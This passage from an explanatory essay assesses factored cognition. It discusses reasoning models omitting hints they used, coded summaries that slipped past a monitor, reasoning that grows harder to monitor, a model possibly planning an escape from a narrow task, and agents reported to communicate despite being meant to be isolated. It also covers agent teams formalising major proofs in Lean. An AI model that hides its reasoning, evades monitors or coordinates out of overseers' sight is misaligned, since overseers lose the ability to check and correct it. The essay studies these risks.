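Fresh contexts hide the rest of the question only while the model answers the subquestions. The model sees the whole question, including any misleading hint, when it writes the subquestions and when it combines the answers. It could therefore write slanted subquestions or ignore a subanswer that conflicts with the conclusion it is biased toward. The tests also don't show how the model reached each subanswer. They show that the final answer depends on "four members", but not whether the model remembered the band's line-up or guessed.

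Planted mistakes are a less useful test for stronger models. A strong model may notice that a step is wrong, correct it and keep its answer. The test would count this as ignoring the reasoning and give a better score to a careless model that copies every mistake. The test with misleading context avoids this problem because the right answer stays the same.

### Reasoning that leaves things out

Models trained to reason also often fail to mention in their reasoning what led them to an answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic put hints about the answer into questions. When the models evidently used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

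Incomplete reasoning can still be useful to a reader. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) found that reading a model's reasoning can be far more effective for spotting misbehaviour than looking only at its actions and answers. In March 2026 OpenAI still described its models' reasoning as generally easy to monitor, and found that the models struggled to control what they wrote in it.

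When the UK AI Security Institute asked models to follow a rule about how they wrote their reasoning, Astra complied in 93% of samples and GPT-5.6 Sol in 48%. Compliance still fell considerably for longer stretches of reasoning. Astra's reasoning was also more compressed and contained more phrases with no clear meaning, though the institute could generally follow it. OpenAI concluded that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol, but found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text.

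Pachocki and colleagues attribute part of the change in control to reinforcement learning and to training on text that other models wrote. They expect reasoning to become harder to monitor as models improve.

Training can also make a model's reasoning more informative about its output. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a reward for such reasoning. Suppose a reader thinks yes and no are equally likely before seeing the reasoning and is 90% sure of the answer afterwards. By Shannon's formula, the reader's uncertainty has fallen from 1 bit to 0.47, so the reasoning supplied 0.53 bits. The method needed no human labels, and it improved monitoring in all three models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately made less informative.

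However, a text can predict an answer without explaining it. The coded loan summaries described earlier gave the second step a lot of information about the right decision, yet a monitor found almost nothing wrong with them. Rewarding informative text could in principle favour such a code unless something else keeps the text readable.

We have the most reason to trust a model's written reasoning when the task is too long for one pass, because the model then has to use the text. But factored cognition produces small subtasks, which a model can do without writing, so it may not need the reasoning it writes for them. Splitting a task finely gives people more intermediate answers to check, but it may make the explanation for each answer less reliable.

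### Looking for an unknown plan

Jenner and colleagues knew which square to examine because every chess puzzle came with its solution. Nobody has a list of the plans a model might consider when it judges whether a tram line is risky, so a probe may find nothing because researchers trained it to detect the wrong plan. A probe may detect information the model never uses, which is why Jenner and colleagues also changed the chess model's internal values and watched the effect. Their methods can confirm a specific hypothesis about a model, but they can't rule out planning that nobody has thought to look for.

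Calculating depth doesn't require such a guess. If a model's depth is 5,000, the calculation rules out a chain of a million operations in any single pass of a subtask. But planning an escape from a narrow task might take far fewer than 5,000 operations, and nobody knows how many. Time horizons don't answer this either, because they estimate what a model can do without writing out its reasoning when a researcher asks it to, not what it does during a simple subtask.

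Using a small model doesn't rule out planning. Leela's chess network is no bigger than an early GPT-2, and it still looks ahead in some positions.

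## Observation of companies and of AI agent teams

Companies routinely divide large tasks among many people. In 2026, AI developers also assigned very large mathematics projects to teams of agents, which are language models that use tools and work on their own for long periods. Both practices show how large tasks get divided outside the laboratory, though neither is an experiment on factored cognition.

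### What companies show about dividing problems

In 2022 Wentworth argued that people are bad at dividing unfamiliar problems, and that anyone who has worked for a while at a company with more than a dozen employees knows it. Most proposals for factored cognition use people, or models that imitate people, so he expected them to have the same difficulty.

Wentworth agreed that some problems divide well, as in production lines and competitive markets where many firms sell interchangeable goods. But if splitting is the main strategy for a hard problem, people have to split every subproblem, then the subproblems of those, and so on. The approach fails if there is even one that nobody can split without missing something crucial. Even a small risk of this at each split adds up, as with errors in a long chain of steps.

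This objection applies mainly to schemes that require every step to be small. A company can give an indivisible subproblem to one good engineer for three months, which a tree of people with 15 minutes each can't do. A designer could allow a few large steps, but then the hardest parts of the problem would also be the hardest to check.

One commenter replied that groups obviously achieve things individuals can't, and that this benefit usually outweighs the bureaucracy. The commenter said that among start-ups funded by Y Combinator, a company's value when its investors cash out is roughly proportional to its number of employees.

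Wentworth answered that a hundred people get more done in a month than one person because they work a hundred times as many hours. For factored cognition, the question is whether they can get more done without any one person doing a very large part of the work. He also thought that companies hire more people because they are valuable, rather than becoming valuable by hiring. He recalled that Instagram had 13 employees when Facebook bought it for $1 billion.

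Another participant guessed, from a handful of mostly programming projects, that a team's output grows with the square root of its size, so a hundred people would produce ten times as much as one. By this rule, the groups of seven in the online shop experiment described earlier should have finished about 2.6 times as much as a lone developer. They finished more than five times as much, but someone else had already divided the work for them. Companies also tend to take on work they can divide, because otherwise they would have little reason to hire. Their success is therefore weak evidence about problems in general.

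### Copies that share a goal

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, thought a tree of AI solvers would have less office politics than a company, because the solvers would be identical copies of a model that is only trying to do its task. A developer could also set up an elaborate procedure once for all the copies, whereas a company has to train each employee. And the tree could be far larger than any company, since each round of amplification adds a layer.

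Wentworth accepted the point about procedures. But he said that if the approach depends on them, they should be more central to the proposals, and testing them on people should be a high priority. Ought was the only group he knew of that had done anything similar. He was not persuaded by the argument from size, because larger bureaucracies seem to have worse problems.

Shah and Wentworth both expected a small team of copies to do better than one person. Shah thought a group of Shahs would do much better than one if they had time to learn a procedure and adapt it. Wentworth thought a group of Wentworths would do fine, mainly because they would end up using few of the copies. So they disagreed mostly about large trees, where neither had direct evidence.

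Wentworth also doubted that shared goals would remove most of the difficulty. At the start-ups of about 20 people where he had worked, employees generally wanted the same thing and didn't compete for credit, but still had plenty of trouble coordinating. Another participant described a shared house early in the Covid pandemic. The residents trusted each other to be honest, yet spent hours each week negotiating which activities to allow. They then agreed that anyone could do as they liked but had to pay the house $1 for each one-in-a-million chance of infection. This greatly reduced the negotiating.

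The residents needed to know how much a risk would cost everyone else, and the price gave them this as a single number. Copies of one model would also have to exchange information whenever each had seen a different part of a problem. Wei Dai pointed to the tree's unlimited free labour, but that labour doesn't give any single solver more time to read.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

Wentworth was much more optimistic about dividing up mathematical problems than any that involve the real world. Two of the largest agent projects of 2026 were in mathematics. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how dozens of Claude agents wrote the first complete computer-checked proof that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. They wrote it in 11 days in the proof language Lean.

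Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995. The agents followed an exposition of it from the same year, according to Xena's *FLT* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard. Buzzard had been formalising a more modern proof himself. The exposition gave the agents a plan to start from, although Lean needs far more detail than a proof written for people.

That plan already divides the problem into parts with short interfaces. If the equation had a solution, mathematicians could use it to construct a Frey curve. One part of the proof shows that a structure attached to this curve can't be broken into simpler pieces. Another shows that the curve is modular, meaning it corresponds to a very symmetric function called a modular form. The last part uses both facts to derive a modular form of a kind that doesn't exist, so the equation has no solution. Someone working on the last part can use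 the fact that the curve is modular without reading the long argument for it.

The agents divided these parts further with Prove2Me, a platform developed at Columbia University. Each unit of work, called a card, was one statement to prove. An agent could split a statement into smaller ones. A shared graph recorded which statements depended on which, so agents could see what was ready to work on. Once an agent had proved a statement, all the others could use it, so the graph provided the table of earlier answers that a plain tree of questions lacks.

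Earlier attempts without the platform had failed. DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026) attributes this to agents losing track of dependencies and duplicating work, which resembles what happened to the volunteers in Ought's relay. In the successful run, people occasionally set priorities or offered encouragement. According to Anthropic's timeline of the run, *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, they wrote no mathematics, and no Lean beyond the one-line statement of the theorem.

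Other agents usually checked that a statement was true as written before anyone worked on it, and they caught several false ones. Lean then checked the proofs. A false intermediate statement could waste the agents' time, but nobody could prove such a statement, so it couldn't make the final result wrong. The remaining risk was that the agents would prove the wrong theorem, so another program confirmed that the final statement matched the one in Lean's standard library.

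A statement in Lean means the same thing to every agent, and once it is proved, an agent can rely on it without trusting whoever proved it. Few other subjects offer interfaces this exact. Agents may interpret a claim such as "the tram line is risky" differently, and an agent that relies on it has to trust whoever made it.

### How much each agent did

The finished proof contains 29,511 theorems, about 533,000 smaller supporting lemmas and 13 million lines of code. That averages about 440 lines per theorem, but only 23 per statement if we count the lemmas too, so by this measure the proof is finely divided.

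The agents' own tasks were much larger. They produced about six billion tokens, or roughly 200,000 per theorem, including planning and failed attempts. MAKER, the system that solved the Tower of Hanoi, limited each reply to 750 tokens. If there were 50 agents, each produced on average about 120 million tokens and proved around 600 theorems.

The agents also used knowledge that wasn't on their cards. On the fourth day, one of them checked a colleague's estimate that a lemma would take a few days. It saw that the proof would need a theorem the project had rated at months of work, but it also found a shortcut that worked for the Frey curve, though not for the more general statement on the card. A solver who had seen only the card would have had no reason to consider the Frey curve and wouldn't have known that the overall proof needed only that case.

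Estimates could also be much too high. On the morning of the fifth day, the shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of another major theorem, but the agents finished it that evening. A designer who wanted to keep every step small would need to know in advance how large each one was, and these agents often didn't know even with the whole plan available.

In the reasoning excerpts that Anthropic published, the agents compare possible routes, look for counterexamples and abandon plans that don't work. Dividing the proof let them work in parallel, but their jobs still required search.

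### A thousand agents and a database

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a second run in which 1,000 agents proved the theorem again in 28.7 hours, without Prove2Me or guidance from a researcher. The agents received 60 statements to prove, the definitions used in those statements, a one-sentence sketch of the route and 47 lemmas from the first run. One agent had instructions to split up the work and assign it to the other 999. The agents used a shared database to claim tasks, leave notes and record finished work, and a grader checked submitted proofs.

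This team used a third as many tokens as the first, or about two million per agent. There were almost 17 agents for each statement on the list, so the agents had to do much of the dividing themselves. Their proof was a seventh as long as the original.

The second run doesn't show that Prove2Me was unnecessary, because the agents used a newer model and had help from the first run, and the database did some of the same work as the platform. Teams seem to need a way to keep their interfaces clear. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when they treat each other as tools with well-defined inputs and outputs, but struggle when they have to deal with each other as long-lived peers with no clear hierarchy.

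### Checking a proof of 15,000 pages

Another team formalised the classification of the finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The proof is probably the longest that people have written, at about 15,000 pages by about 100 mathematicians. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how staff at Axiom Math directed dozens of agents that translated the proof into 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days.

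The agents started from a blueprint based on the published proof. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that the project had 100 milestones and about 2.05 million declarations, mostly definitions and statements. Declarations averaged 21 lines, close to the 23 lines per statement in the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, while milestones averaged 431,000 lines. Again, the pieces Lean checked were far smaller than the jobs the agents had to organise.

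The original classification is some evidence against Wentworth's pessimism, since a hundred people did divide a very hard and unfamiliar problem. But they had to discover how to divide it. In 1954 Richard Brauer emphasised a strategy using symmetries that cancel themselves out when applied twice, such as a half turn. In 1963 Walter Feit and John Thompson proved that every simple group contains such a symmetry, apart from some elementary ones, so the strategy could apply to all the others. The work took decades, and each person's share took longer than 15 minutes.

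Lean also exposed mistakes in the published proof. Most were minor, such as misprints, errors in tables and missing hypotheses, but 34 problems were more noteworthy. A missing hypothesis is a fault in an interface, because another mathematician may use the theorem in a case it doesn't cover. One published argument was flawed, so the team had to use a different approach. Checking a small random sample of steps could easily have missed that flaw, but Lean checks every step.

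### Agents that were supposed to be isolated

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents had communicated with one another even though they were supposed to be isolated.

Many arguments for factored cognition assume that this doesn't happen. In MAKER's voting scheme, with a 1% error rate per vote and a required lead of three votes, a wrong answer wins about once in 970,000 steps if the votes are independent. If the later voters saw and copied the first vote on 1% of steps, those steps would go wrong 1% of the time, and a run of a million steps would contain about 100 wrong moves instead of about one.

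Withholding context also works only if solvers can't get the information elsewhere. If solvers can communicate, they may pass on a misleading hint that a fresh context would have kept out, or reconstruct a task that none of them was supposed to see. A reviewer who hears from the work's author may no longer judge it independently.

METR's finding matters most for long-running agents, because a model call that receives two numbers and returns one has far fewer opportunities to communicate than an agent that can use software for hours. Developers who rely on independence should still test it rather than assume that separate instructions are enough to ensure it.

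Agents on the mathematical teams were supposed to share their work, and the teams didn't depend on isolating them. If Lean, a proof checker, accepts a proof, the proof is valid no matter how many agents discussed it. Independence matters more when developers have no such checker and rely on votes or reviewers instead, as they would for a judgment about a tram line.

Martin says that none of the agents had internet access, a classifier checked each command before it ran, and a monitor later reviewed everything the team did. These safeguards didn't rely on the agents' isolation from each other.

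### Successes without a comparison group

Companies are more likely to publish projects that worked, so these accounts are a biased sample, and outsiders can't tell how many other projects went unpublished. Failures appear in the published accounts mostly as background. The 11 days that Anthropic reports for Fermat's Last Theorem cover only the successful run, although about 7% of the proof's non-boilerplate lines came from earlier failed attempts. According to Martin, more than half of the runs with 100 agents on a single machine had to be stopped or restarted because the machine ran out of resources.

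The projects also had no comparison group. To measure what dividing the work contributed, researchers could give a single agent the same six billion tokens, or have 50 agents work on the theorem without communicating. They could also give a team small cards and hide the rest of the plan from each agent. That team might do worse than Anthropic's, whose agents could look beyond their own cards, but the experiment would be a much better test of factored cognition.

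Both theorems already had proofs, and Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* describes a similar project based on a 7,500-page reference work. The Next Web reported in *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* that Buzzard said we learn nothing about mathematics from the result on Fermat's Last Theorem, only what formalisation can now do. AI systems can also find new proofs. Anthropic contrasts its project with AI-driven work on the Riemann hypothesis, which produced new mathematics. But a new proof is evidence for factored cognition only if small, separate steps produced it, and a capable model may have found the main idea in one long piece of reasoning.

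Agents without a known proof to follow can produce many correct results without knowing whether they are making progress. Maier (2026), in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*, describes a public attempt to settle whether P equals NP, or whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. After about 20 hours, 117 agents had produced 457 lemmas that passed Lean's check, but Maier saw no sign that an answer was any closer. Lean can confirm that the lemmas are true, but not whether any of them will be part of a proof. The attempt is weak evidence against agent teams, because 20 hours is very little time for a question that has been open since 1971.
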